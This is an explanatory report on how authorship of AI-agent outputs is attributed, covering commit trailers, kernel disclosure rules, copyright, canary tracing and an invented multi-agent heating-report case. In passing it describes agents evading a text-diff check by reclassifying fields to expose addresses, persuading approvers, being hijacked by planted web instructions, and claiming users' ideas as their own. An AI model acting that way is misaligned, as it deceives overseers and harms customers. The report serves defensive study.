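### Labels, binding acts and rules set in advance

| Kind of designation | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive label | "Drafted by security-writer" | Evidence that another agent drafted it |
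| Binding act | Dana publishes the report as the firm's official advice | Evidence that Dana had no authority to publish, or that someone else used her account |
| Rule set in advance | "The head of security is the author of every security report" | A reason the rule doesn't cover this report |

A label is a claim about how the text was produced, so a transcript can show that it is false. Dana can validly publish a report without having written any of it, so a transcript can't refute a binding act like publishing in the same way.

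The personal essay *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* describes how its writer labels messages answered with the help of AI agents. A message the writer wrote and sent by hand has no label. If the writer supplied the words and an agent refined and sent them, the label is "I wrote this with my Ragenie". If the writer only gave directions, the label includes "my Ragbot handled this one" and a statement that the writer reads every reply. An earlier version of the labels recorded which review process each message had been through, but recipients only wanted to know whose words they were reading. When unsure which label applies, the writer chooses the one that claims less. There is no label for "mostly wrote it", and the writer can't use "I wrote this with my Ragenie" on a message they haven't read.

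This scheme doesn't capture all AI involvement, since AI may have helped with the research or polished the wording of an unlabelled message. The essay also describes executives whose staff answered letters and signed them with the executive's name, sometimes without the executive seeing them. Those signatures were binding, but they would have been false as statements of who wrote the letters.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, build a whole system around the binding act. They study dataspaces, where organisations exchange data under contracts that software enforces. An AI agent may draft the rules on who can see what, and those rules may then govern other agents, or the same one. Lee and Lee define the author as "the party whose act makes an artifact binding", whoever wrote the text. In their design:

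1. The agent drafts a policy.
2. A person reviews the draft.
3. If the person approves, a separate service issues a proof of approval.
4. The publishing system accepts a policy only with that proof, which no agent can produce.

An agent can write every word of a policy and still not be its author. Lee and Lee prove that nothing an agent does by itself can change the published rules, as long as the approval service and the other trusted parts work as described. They call this result shallow by design, because it follows from taking the power to publish away from agents. An agent can still persuade the approver to publish something harmful.

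An agent can change a rule's effect without the approver noticing. Researchers made 90 small edits to an agreement and compared its effects on 344,512 requests for data. Without a filter, 75 of the edits changed what the agreement permitted or required. Six of those changed only how the system classified a field. If a policy hides "sensitive" fields, for example, an agent can expose customers' addresses by reclassifying them as ordinary, without changing the policy's wording. A program that checked for changes in the policy text passed all six. Under this definition, the approver would then be the author of a rule whose effect they had never seen. The definition works well for finding who put a rule into force, but a developer who wants to know where the bad classification came from has to go back to the drafting agent's run, and perhaps to whoever planted an instruction in the data it read.

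Rules set in advance remove the need to decide on attribution each time. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, attributes a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) to the person who created the automation that opened it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites this rule from GitHub's documentation and notes that, as a result, that person can't approve the pull request. Under this rule, someone who set up an automation in March may be named as the source of code it writes in October for a problem they have never heard of.

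### The fields of a software commit

Software developers have the most detailed system for naming authors. In the version-tracking program Git, a saved set of changes is called a commit. Suppose security-writer fixes a weakness at Dana's request, and Priya adds the fix to the firm's main code. The record might be:

```
Author:     security-writer <security-writer@firm.example>
Committer:  Priya <priya@firm.example>

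    Expire password-reset links after ten minutes

    Co-authored-by: Dana <dana@firm.example>
    Signed-off-by: Dana <dana@firm.example>
    Signed-off-by: Priya <priya@firm.example>
```

The last three lines are trailers, which are lines of text in a fixed format at the end of the message.

| Field | What it is for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Names whoever made the change | Git accepts whatever name the software or user enters |
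| Committer | Names whoever created this commit, perhaps from someone else's change | Whether that person read the change |
| Co-authored-by | Shares the credit | What each contributor did |
| Signed-off-by | Certifies that the signer may submit the change under the project's terms | Whether the signer wrote any of it |
| Cryptographic signature, if there is one | Shows which key signed the commit | Whether the key's holder wrote the change |

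The author field and the first sign-off can point to different authors. The sign-offs on a patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, show the route the patch took towards Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. In the kernel's instructions, as they appear in a 2025 proposal to amend them, the first sign-off signals the primary author. By that convention, Dana is the primary author of the fix, although the author field names security-writer.

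Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with the terms that govern their use. Their preprint came out in August 2026, with a revised version in September. They archived 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven providers, and found that the agents' documented defaults differ considerably:

| Coding agent | Whom the record names |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | The agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a signature and a link to the session's log |
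| Devin | The Devin bot, for commits its chat agent makes |
| Cursor's cloud agents | A signature and badge show that the commit came from Cursor, but the documentation doesn't settle whether the author is the person or the agent |
| Claude Code | A co-author line names the model active in the session, and users can turn it off |

The same work could therefore have the agent as its author in one tool and as a removable co-author in another. A manager who counted AI-written commits by searching the author field would find Copilot's but could miss Claude Code's. The name given can also be a model, as in Claude Code's line, or a product, as in Cursor's badge. Dana couldn't tell from either whether Marlow or security-writer made the change, and a line that names the session's model might not reflect a fallback on Anthropic's servers. Copilot's link to the session log is more useful for finding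 this out, as long as the firm still has the log.

Names on comments and approvals vary too. Claude Code replies to reviewers under the user's GitHub account, and only a label in the text distinguishes its replies from the user's own. Cursor offers a product that can approve a pull request by itself if it rates the risk below a limit the customer has set. Cursor's automations run under the account of the person who configured them until someone transfers them to the team, so an approval in that person's name might be Cursor's judgement. GitHub's audit log has a field for whether an AI agent performed an action, but Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would fill it in for such an automation.

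Cursor's terms nonetheless make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Farrag and Saber accept that people can stay responsible for a check they have delegated, but object that nobody can tell from the record whether a person made the check. The log's listed fields for a submitted review don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they examined, and GitHub keeps the log of reviews for only 180 days.

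GitHub and Cursor can record different outcomes for the same pull request. Cursor's merge queue, which combines approved changes in order, has supported settings that speed up testing by creating temporary pull requests. After a successful run with these settings, GitHub may list the original pull request as "closed", which normally suggests that nobody used it, while Cursor treats it as merged. Neither record mentions the discrepancy. The records don't disagree about who wrote the change, but anyone who gives credit by counting merged pull requests on GitHub would leave that work out.

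All of this comes from vendors' documentation, and a team's real commits may look different. The evidence is weakest for claims that the documentation omits something. Farrag and Saber first reported eight things that the documentation didn't cover, but later readers found five of them there. Their claim about Cursor had to be narrowed after a reader found the page on signatures and badges.

### The Linux kernel's rule on AI assistance

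The Linux kernel project has a firm rule about who can sign off on code, but has struggled with labels that describe AI involvement. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, the statement that a contributor has the right to submit the code. The human who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, check the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

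The kernel project has changed its position on labels several times. The 2025 proposal would have added a line such as "Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3" to any patch that a tool had largely written. Steven Rostedt suggested treating an AI as another developer and crediting it whenever a human would get credit for the same help. Cook (2025) replied that the kernel already had tags for that, and illustrated the difficulty of using them for an AI by writing a co-developer line and a sign-off for "LLM" with a mock email address ending in "legal.standing".

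By early 2026 the project had settled on an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. In July, *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. But they would have helped someone trying to find every patch affected by a fault in one model. Someone in the same debate pointed out that the harness had started to matter too, since a developer can run one harness with different models. Even the longer tag therefore left it unclear what to name.

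In October the kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the tag. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash. Readers could therefore learn very little from a missing tag, although a tag that was present did tell them something. If half of all the changes had involved AI, and every tag was accurate, 44% of the untagged changes would have involved it too.

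Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people learn from a rule what a project expects, even if some of them break it. Torvalds answered that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. When Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* covered the exchange, the tag's removal was still a proposal. The project's current page on coding assistants no longer mentions the tag, which an earlier copy required.

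The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to be open in their changelogs and cover letters about where content came from. A cover letter introduces a set of patches and doesn't automatically become part of the Git history, so someone who investigates a faulty line in five years may have to search the mailing list for the letter.

Kubernetes, another large open-source project, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line, according to an LWN report quoted in a reply on the kernel mailing list. Under that rule, a commit would normally name only humans even if an AI wrote the code.

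### Journals, copyright and contracts

Scientific journals also have rules about who can be named as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Since 2023 it has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors have to disclose how they used AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, takes the same position and adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

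If Dana and Priya published their findings in such a journal, the rule would exclude both Marlow and security-writer as authors for the same reason, so it wouldn't help decide between them. The disclosure could help if the journal required enough detail, but "we used Claude to draft the text" would be true of either agent.

United States copyright law reaches a similar result for different reasons. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture generated by a system he called the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as the sole author. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human being to have authored the work in the first instance. The court didn't decide whether Thaler was himself the author because he built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument.

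How much a human must contribute is therefore still a matter of degree. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office took the view that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output of current systems to make the user its author. A person can still have copyright in text of their own that survives in the output, in a creative arrangement of the material, or in sufficiently creative changes to it. In Dana's report, Priya's paragraph could qualify, and so could an arrangement of the sections if Dana had made one. The sentences that security-writer generated would have no author under copyright law, even though security-writer's run produced them.

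Somebody has to be bound by a contract's words even when no human chose them, so contract law needs a rule for attributing them. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. It lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party can't escape attribution just because the result was unexpected.

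Suppose Marlow asks a purchasing agent to order licences for a security scanner, and it orders 500 instead of the 50 needed. If the firm uses the agent for purchasing, the order counts as the firm's in its dealings with the seller. The seller doesn't need to know how many agents took part, but the firm does if it wants to prevent a repeat. The model law doesn't settle whether Marlow wrote the wrong number or the purchasing agent misread the right one, so the firm has to find out from its own logs.

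### Whether an author must be able to answer for the work

The journals' rules and the kernel's rest on the same argument. Readers use an author's name to find someone who can explain the work, correct it and take the consequences if it is fraudulent. An AI agent can generate an explanation, but it can't lose its job, pay damages or be held to a promise. It may also no longer exist. Lee and Lee make this last point about dataspaces, where an organisation signs the contract but a temporary process several delegations away handles the data. On this argument, only a person or an organisation can be an author.

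An obvious objection is that this identifies who is accountable but doesn't describe how the work was made. A novelist who died last year wrote her books but can no longer answer for them. An executive can answer for a letter that an assistant wrote. If "author" means the person who answers for the work, the firm still needs another word for whoever wrote the sentences, and it still faces the same factual questions about how the work was produced.

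Defenders of the argument can accept most of this by treating authorship as a position that a community gives to someone, for which a contribution is necessary but not sufficient. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, takes a view of this kind and separates the factual question of "who did what" from the question of which contributions justify calling a person the author. Cao doesn't think counting manual steps can answer the second question, or that choosing the final version is always enough to make someone the author. Somebody can write a hundred prompts and pick the best result without leaving the range of options the system offered.

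Cao's test is whether a person's reasons shaped the work as it developed. The person's reasons must be able to form and change during the work, the person must reflect on them before adopting them, the reasons must affect what happens next, and the person must be able to reject the system's direction and choose another. Cao also requires some way to trace the work back to the person, and accepts that meeting all these conditions doesn't fully establish authorship. Dana would do badly on this test if she only asked for a report and forwarded it, but better if she read the draft, decided that it exaggerated the danger of one flaw, and sent security-writer back to test that flaw.

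Cao's conditions show a weakness in purely formal accountability. A firm can make Dana answerable by putting her name on the report, even if she had no time to read it and couldn't have judged it. The firm then has someone to blame, but a reader who wants an explanation can't get one from her. Farrag and Saber connect this risk to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The same weakness appears on GitHub, which by default won't run certain automated checks on an agent's code until a person clicks a button. The checks run whether or not that person has read the code.

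The reply therefore seems right about what a name proves, and the argument about why somebody's name should be there. A firm can satisfy both by keeping two fields, since a single "author" field would leave the reader guessing whether it names who is answerable or who drafted the work. Entering "Answerable: Dana" would be a binding act, which Dana has to accept. "Drafted by: security-writer, run 4182" would be a description, which the harness can fill in and a developer can check.

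### Credit for an enzyme system

The wording of a credit can matter a lot. Suppose an AI company announces that its agent helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university laboratory replies that it had already studied the system for years and given its findings to the agent.

Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" is a modest claim that allows for years of earlier work by other people. A reader who heard only that the agent had discovered an enzyme system would get a very different idea of who did what. The company has a commercial interest in the credit and the laboratory has a scientific one, so neither account is enough to settle the matter.

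An investigator could settle more of the dispute with dated evidence, such as the laboratory's notebooks and drafts, the text the agent received, and transcripts of its responses. If the central finding appears first in the laboratory's material, the laboratory should get the credit for it, though the agent might still deserve some for a later step, such as a prediction that an experiment confirmed. If the finding appears only in the agent's output, the company's case is stronger. The agent's own claim to the idea would count for little, because the agents that Wu and colleagues tested often presented a user's suggestion as their own.

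A journal's byline wouldn't resolve the dispute, because journal rules would exclude the agent regardless of what the transcripts showed. Crediting a product name in the announcement would also be imprecise, because the name could refer to one model in one conversation or to many agents with different tasks.

### Finding the owner when no name is given

Sometimes an agent's work has no trustworthy name on it. Certificates that tie an agent to an owner, like those of the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, help only if the agent carries one. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) look for the account behind an agent that carries no identification.

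Attribution is difficult because the evidence is split between two parties. The victim of a scam or an attack can see what the agent does but not which account pays for its model. The model's vendor has logs for every account but can't see what the agent does with the output. Chocron and colleagues give the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI separately noticed strange behaviour in its own tests, but nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The link emerged only when the two investigations came together.

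Their method connects the two halves with canaries, which are distinctive signals that investigators put where the agent will read them:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, picks several canaries at random and keeps the choice secret.
2. It puts them in material the agent is about to read, such as a reply to the agent's message.
3. It notes when the agent reads the material, and sends the canaries and that short span of time to the vendor.
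4. The vendor searches its logs for model calls that contain enough of the canaries, and finds the session and account they belong to.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer-service message. This works if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, but an owner who is trying to hide could remove the code by running a program that rewrites everything before the model reads it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use the meaning of the material as the canary, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs that information to respond sensibly, so removing it also makes the agent worse at its job.

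Meanings are less distinctive than codes, which is one reason to use several signals. Suppose a million sessions are active in the time span, and each signal appears by chance in 1% of them, independently of the others. One signal would match about 10,000 unrelated sessions. Three together would match about one, and four together would match one only about 1% of the time. A shorter time span includes fewer sessions and so produces fewer false matches.

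In tests on agents that handled communication, websites and cyber tasks, Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with the simple codes when nobody tried to evade them. They also report that the signals based on meaning remained detectable after deliberate rewriting, and that vendors could search their logs at a practical scale.

The method depends on an honest vendor that keeps its logs and answers authorised requests, so it cannot identify an owner who runs the model on their own hardware. The agent must also still be reading input. If Dana found an unsigned report in a shared folder a month after its agent had stopped, a canary could no longer reach the agent. Even when the vendor identifies the account holder, that person may not have intended the harm, since a malicious web page can take over an agent whose owner gave it an ordinary task. The session log may contain the page's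 instructions, which would help show what happened.

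## When the criteria name different agents

Applying all six criteria correctly to one report can give five different answers. The invented case below contains more disagreement than most real reports would, which makes it easier to see what each criterion depends on.

A property company gives its staff an assistant called Mira, which has its own persona prompt and email account. Other agents do most of the work that appears under Mira's name.

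1. A user asks Mira for a report on a building's heating costs.
2. A manager, here a simple program with fixed rules, assigns the request to an agent called Otto, which runs on model A.
3. Otto's run writes an opening of 250 tokens and starts a subagent, O-2, to finish the report.
4. The company set up O-2 for model A too, but a fallback switches it to model B before it writes anything.
5. O-2 composes 600 tokens. It also repeats 150 tokens word for word from last year's report by another agent, Vera, which ran on model C. It then saves the finished report of 1,000 tokens.
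6. Both runs have Mira's persona prompt, so the report speaks as Mira, and a script emails it from Mira's account.
7. An editor files the report in the company's library with the byline "Vera", perhaps because last year's report had that name on it.

| Criterion | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The name and voice in the text | Mira |
| Routing | Inbound: the agent that the manager chose | Otto |
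| Process lineage | The root run | Otto |
| Model identity | The model that generated the most tokens | Model B, with 750 |
| Authored text | The agent that composed the most tokens | O-2, with 600 |
| Human designation | The byline | Vera |

Of the 15 pairs that the six answers make, only routing and process lineage agree. Model B can't match the other answers because it is a model and they are agents. If the company treats whichever model served an agent's requests as that agent's model, model B corresponds to O-2, and a second pair agrees.

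Model B's total includes the passage that O-2 repeated. If a file tool had pasted the passage in, model B would have generated 600 tokens, and the other 150 would count toward model C's total.

### Changing the rule for routing or lineage

Two of the rules in the table have common alternatives. Outbound routing returns Mira because the script used Mira's account. The nearest-run rule returns O-2 because O-2's run saved the finished file.

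| Routing rule | Lineage rule | Criteria that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound | Root run | Routing and lineage, on Otto |
| Outbound | Root run | Persona and routing, on Mira |
| Inbound | Nearest run | Lineage and authored text, on O-2 |
| Outbound | Nearest run | Persona and routing, on Mira; lineage and authored text, on O-2 |

Two companies with identical logs could therefore disagree about which agent has the most support, just because they wrote their rules differently.

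Some evidence suggests which lineage rule people would expect. One experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which a human gave instructions and an AI carried out a hack, or the reverse. When the party that carried out the hack had a medium degree of autonomy, participants blamed it more than the party that gave the instructions, whichever one was the AI. By analogy, many readers would probably expect the report to be O-2's, not Otto's. But a hack is a deliberate wrong, and people may judge a heating report differently.

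### Changing one fact at a time

To find out what each criterion depends on, change one fact in the case, keep the rest the same, and apply all six again.

| Change | Answers that move |
|---|---|
| The fallback doesn't happen, and O-2 stays on model A | Model identity, from B to A |
| Both runs get the persona prompt of another assistant, Iris | Persona, from Mira to Iris |
| The editor types "Otto" in the byline | Human designation, from Vera to Otto |
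| The manager chooses an agent called Pia, which does everything Otto did | Routing and lineage, from Otto to Pia |
| O-2 copies 600 tokens from Vera's report and composes only 150 | Authored text, from O-2 to Vera |

Four of the changes affect only one criterion's answer. Changing the route affects two, routing and lineage, because an assignment normally starts the run, but they can be separated. If the manager assigns the task to Pia and Otto takes it from Pia's queue, routing returns Pia and lineage still returns Otto. If the manager chooses Otto, but Pia had started Otto's run earlier that day for another job, routing returns Otto and lineage returns Pia.

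So each criterion can change while the other five stay the same, and this is enough to show that none of them reduces to the others. If persona did, there would be some function *f* with

*c*_persona(*o*) = *f*(*c*_routing(*o*), *c*_lineage(*o*), *c*_model(*o*), *c*_text(*o*), *c*_designation(*o*))

for every output *o*. The original report and the Iris version have the same five answers on the right but different answers on the left, so no such function exists. The same argument works for each of the other criteria.

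The changes are somewhat artificial. For example, models A and B wouldn't word a report the same way, and the test assumes that the shares stay the same. It shows that the criteria can name different agents, but not how often they do.

### Which criteria go together in practice

In ordinary use, several of the criteria usually agree. *AgenTag* (2026) describes a program that identifies which coding agent opened a pull request. On 33,580 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by humans, the program reached a weighted F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. Nearly all of its success came from how the agents described their changes, and little came from the code. It still worked after the researchers removed the lines in which agents disclosed themselves. An agent's way of writing was therefore good evidence of which product did the work.

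This is probably because a commercial coding agent comes as a package, with its own instructions, harness and usual models. The score fell to 0.84 when every agent counted equally, regardless of how many pull requests it had opened, so the rarer agents seem to have been harder to recognise. The effect of a project's own instruction files remains untested. A company that gives several agents the same persona, as Mira's does, removes much of the difference that such a program relies on.

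Human designation and authored text are less closely connected. *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites earlier studies in which writers' claims of authorship differed from their measured contributions. In one experiment, the two moved in opposite directions. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a named coach, "Emma". On a seven-point scale, writers' sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of that difference may come from the type of document rather than the AI suggestions.

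Writers whose AI suggestions imitated a sample of their own writing felt about 0.43 points more ownership than writers who received generic suggestions, although they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Feeling that a text is yours is different from putting your name on it, but the feeling probably influences how people decide on a byline. An agent that writes in the editor's style might therefore get less credit even though it wrote more of the text.

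### Majority votes and contribution scores

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to credit whoever the most criteria name. Two of the six criteria name Otto and nobody else is named by more than one, so Otto gets the credit. Otto composed only a quarter of the report, and both criteria name it for the same reason, that the manager gave it the task.

The result also depends on which rules are used. Mira wins under outbound routing, O-2 wins under the nearest-run rule, and the two tie if both rules are used, with no votes for Otto. The editor could also give Otto a third vote by changing the byline, but this would add no information about how the report was produced.

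A score that weighs contributions seems fairer than a vote. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) divides what an agent produces into content it introduced, content it derived from earlier material, and content it carried over. The method traces each valuable part of the final output back to the agents it depended on and divides the credit for that part equally among them. In the paper's example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, agent C rewords it, and agent E answers the question directly from B's version. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none because the answer didn't need the rewording.

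Suppose the only valuable part of the heating report is the finding that a boiler is about to fail, which comes from Vera's old passage. If Vera counts as a participant, Vera and O-2 each get half the credit and Otto gets none. But if the only valuable part is Otto's opening summary, which no other agent contributed to, Otto gets all the credit. Someone has to decide which parts of the report are valuable before the method can calculate credit, and the answer depends on what the report is for.

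The method works from a single log, which makes it more practical than the usual alternative of rerunning the task with every combination of agents. On 50 medical questions, the two approaches ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.81), and the new method needed a seventh as many model calls. In that test the agents worked independently, unlike Otto and O-2. The method also uses a language model to determine which content depends on which, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is a single correct answer.

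### A fixed ranking

A company could instead rank the criteria in a fixed order, such as human designation first, then authored text, then lineage. In this case, Vera would be the author for every purpose, so a developer correcting a wrong figure in O-2's section would start with an agent that took no part in the work. If authored text came first, O-2 would always be the author, and a reader looking for someone accountable for the report would get the name of a subagent that may no longer exist.

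All six criteria give an answer here, so the first one in the ranking determines authorship. The other five matter only when the first gives no answer, for example because the editor left the byline blank.

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason to distrust any permanent order. They tested a medical consulting system in which several agents discuss a case, replacing the model behind one agent at a time and measuring the effect on the whole system. The ranking of the agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by their effect on ethical reasoning. For example, replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement. A developer who ranked the agents once, by accuracy, would have kept the Specialist's model even though it was lowering the ethics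 score the most.

The one strength of a fixed ranking is that nobody can adjust it after an argument starts. GitHub's rule that a pull request belongs to whoever created the automation has this strength. Such a rule suits an organisation that asks the same question thousands of times, but not a report that people will use in several different ways.

### Choice by purpose and the convenient author

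The remaining option is to choose the criterion that suits the purpose of the attribution, as the earlier matching of purposes to criteria suggests. A developer correcting O-2's figure, for example, would start with the nearest run.

Lu and colleagues also provide some support for this approach. They wanted to know which agents' prompts were most worth improving. When they chose one agent by measuring the effect of removing it, and then improved its prompt, the systems completed 44.2% of tasks. When they chose the agent by measuring the effect of improving its prompt, the systems completed 48.0%. The gain is modest, but it came from measuring the effect of the change they planned to make.

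Choosing a criterion by purpose still fails in one respect here, because somebody made the human designation badly. A reader who wants to know who answers for the report should look at that designation, which names Vera. But Vera is software, wrote 15% of the report and had no part in producing it.

A more serious objection is that people could choose a purpose to get the author they want. If a tenant loses money because of the wrong figure, the company could say that the byline was there to give credit, and name Vera as the author. But if the report wins a prize, the company could claim authorship because it commissioned the report.

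Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, show how much can depend on who is available to blame, even when the person deciding has nothing to gain. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical answers in the same case ended up with very different ones:

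| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, one juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, the third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The middle juror kept the three remaining parties in roughly the same proportions. The last juror more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the company's. Overall, if the company should have absorbed all of the AI's share, 71 of 97 judgments misplaced some of it on the victim or user. If the remaining parties should have kept the same proportions, 26 of 95 judgments gave the victim or user extra blame. Removing one candidate can therefore change how much blame the others get, so whoever decides which candidates count has a lot of influence over the result.

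The jurors later learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Few then moved a share across a threshold that decided who had to pay, and those who did explained the change without mentioning the rule or the money. They were only a small number of people, and something other than the rule may have changed their minds. Still, this is a reason not to rely on the explanation someone gives afterwards for choosing a criterion.

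The usual reply is that the company must declare the purpose of the attribution beforehand. When the manager assigns the task, the company could attach a note saying that the attribution will be used to correct errors and inform readers. This would stop the company from switching to "credit" after a complaint. But the company could still declare only harmless purposes, and the note wouldn't help a tenant whose loss nobody foresaw.

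The reply works much better if the company also records all six answers, whatever the purpose. The purpose then determines which recorded answer to read, and a tenant with a different purpose can read another. Anyone who adds a purpose later should date it, give a reason, and leave the original in place. For liability, a court or statute should choose the criterion anyway, since the company has an interest in the outcome.

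### A record with one field per criterion

The record needs a short heading that identifies the exact version of the report by its hash, the declared purposes and the candidates. For each answer, it also needs the evidence and a level of confidence. The levels can follow the earlier division of lineage links: high for instrumented evidence, medium for inferences and low for an agent's own declarations. The record also keeps "unknown" separate from "none". For the heating report, the record would be:

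| Field | Answer | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Mira | The logged system prompts of both runs, and the text | High |
| Inbound routing | Otto | The manager's log | High |
| Outbound routing | Mira | The mail server's log | High |
| Root run | Otto | The harness's record of what started each run | High |
| Nearest run | O-2 | The file store's record of the final save | High |
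| Model identity | Model B 750 tokens, model A 250 | The model named in each response | High |
| Authored text | O-2 600 tokens, Otto 250, Vera 150 | A comparison of the report with everything the two runs had read | Medium |
| Human designation | Vera | The byline, entered from the editor's account | High |
| Reason for the byline | Unknown | The editor left no note | – |
| Person who answers for the report | None | The library has no sign-off from anyone | Medium |

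High confidence in "Vera" means only that the editor entered that name. The authored-text row shows how misleading it would be to name Vera as the report's writer. Routing and lineage each have two rows so that nobody has to choose between the rules in advance.

Other classification schemes also have to account for missing answers. *VerifyMAS* (2026) describes a system that lists the agent or agents responsible for a failure. The list is empty when the system can't identify anyone with confidence, but it is also empty for some other verdicts, so a reader has to check the accompanying label to know what an empty list means. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student software projects, sorts specifications into those written by an agent, those written by a human and those whose authorship is undeclared. It counts a specification as human only if the student stated that no agent was involved,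 and warns that an agent may have produced the undeclared ones. An output with a blank byline should likewise be classified as undeclared, not as human.

The record must also cover later edits. *Tracybot* (2026), a tool that links code to the prompts behind it, keeps the AI attribution after a small change such as reformatting and removes it after a major human rewrite. This is a sensible rule for attributing the current wording, but a rewritten passage can still contain the agent's original idea. So if the editor rewrites O-2's section, the company should add a new version of the record and keep the old one.

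In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue that better records can't solve the whole problem. They designed a workshop exercise in which groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a complete log of what the AI agents did. The groups must say who thought of the central framing, whose view won a disagreement, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting, and who is accountable if the main claim is wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues expect the log to give no definitive answers. They cite research in which people often forgot whether an idea was theirs or an AI's, especially when they had worked on it together. When work is joint in this way, the missing information may never have existed.

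Their argument is strongest for people who think through a problem in conversation with an agent. The exchange between Otto and O-2 was entirely in text, so a log can capture far more of it. But if the user had suggested the boiler theory after talking to a colleague, the log could show only when the theory first appeared in writing. The exercise is weak evidence, since the people who expect the log to fail are also building the materials.

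### Comparison with the April 2026 faceted proposal

Xexéo's proposal of April 2026 also replaces a single label with several fields, which it calls facets. Its scales describe how AI took part in the work:

| Facet | What it describes | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Later changes to the text | F0 (none) to F4 (restructuring the whole) |
| Generation | How the text came about | G0 (human-written) to G5 (a multi-step process) |
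| Evaluation | Who reviewed it | E0 (nobody) to E4 (several stages or independent reviewers) |
| Intent | Why the writer used AI | I0 (no purpose or an unspecified one) to I4 (help with the ideas) |
| Control | Who directed the work | C0 (a human) to C4 (a largely autonomous process) |
| Traceability | Whether anyone can reconstruct the work | T0 (no) to T4 (yes, with independent verification) |

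The first three facets form a short version for everyday use. The heating report would get F0, G5, I3 (for generating new text), C4 and T3 (for full logs). Its evaluation level is harder to assign because nothing shows whether the editor read the report, and the scale has no level for "unknown". The lowest intent level, I0, covers both having no purpose and not specifying one.

None of the five changes in the earlier table would alter these levels. If Otto became Pia, Mira became Iris, and the byline changed, the report would still be G5 and C4. The change of model would appear only in a separate field for the tools used. Xexéo mentions model identity as a possible future facet, but no facet records which agent did the work. The proposal was designed for scholars who write with an AI system, and they usually know which one they used.

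However, the six criteria don't cover whether anyone checked the report or why someone used AI for it. The evaluation level may matter more than all the names to a reader deciding whether to trust the heating figures. The company should add the evaluation level to its record, with "unknown" as one of the allowed values.

It should be cautious about adding all the others. Xexéo warns that more facets could lead to fatigue, inconsistency and false precision. He is inconsistent himself when he uses the proposal's own production as a test case, rating its traceability T2 in one place and T3 in another. If the scale's designer can disagree with himself about a text he helped to write, other people will need clear instructions and some practice.

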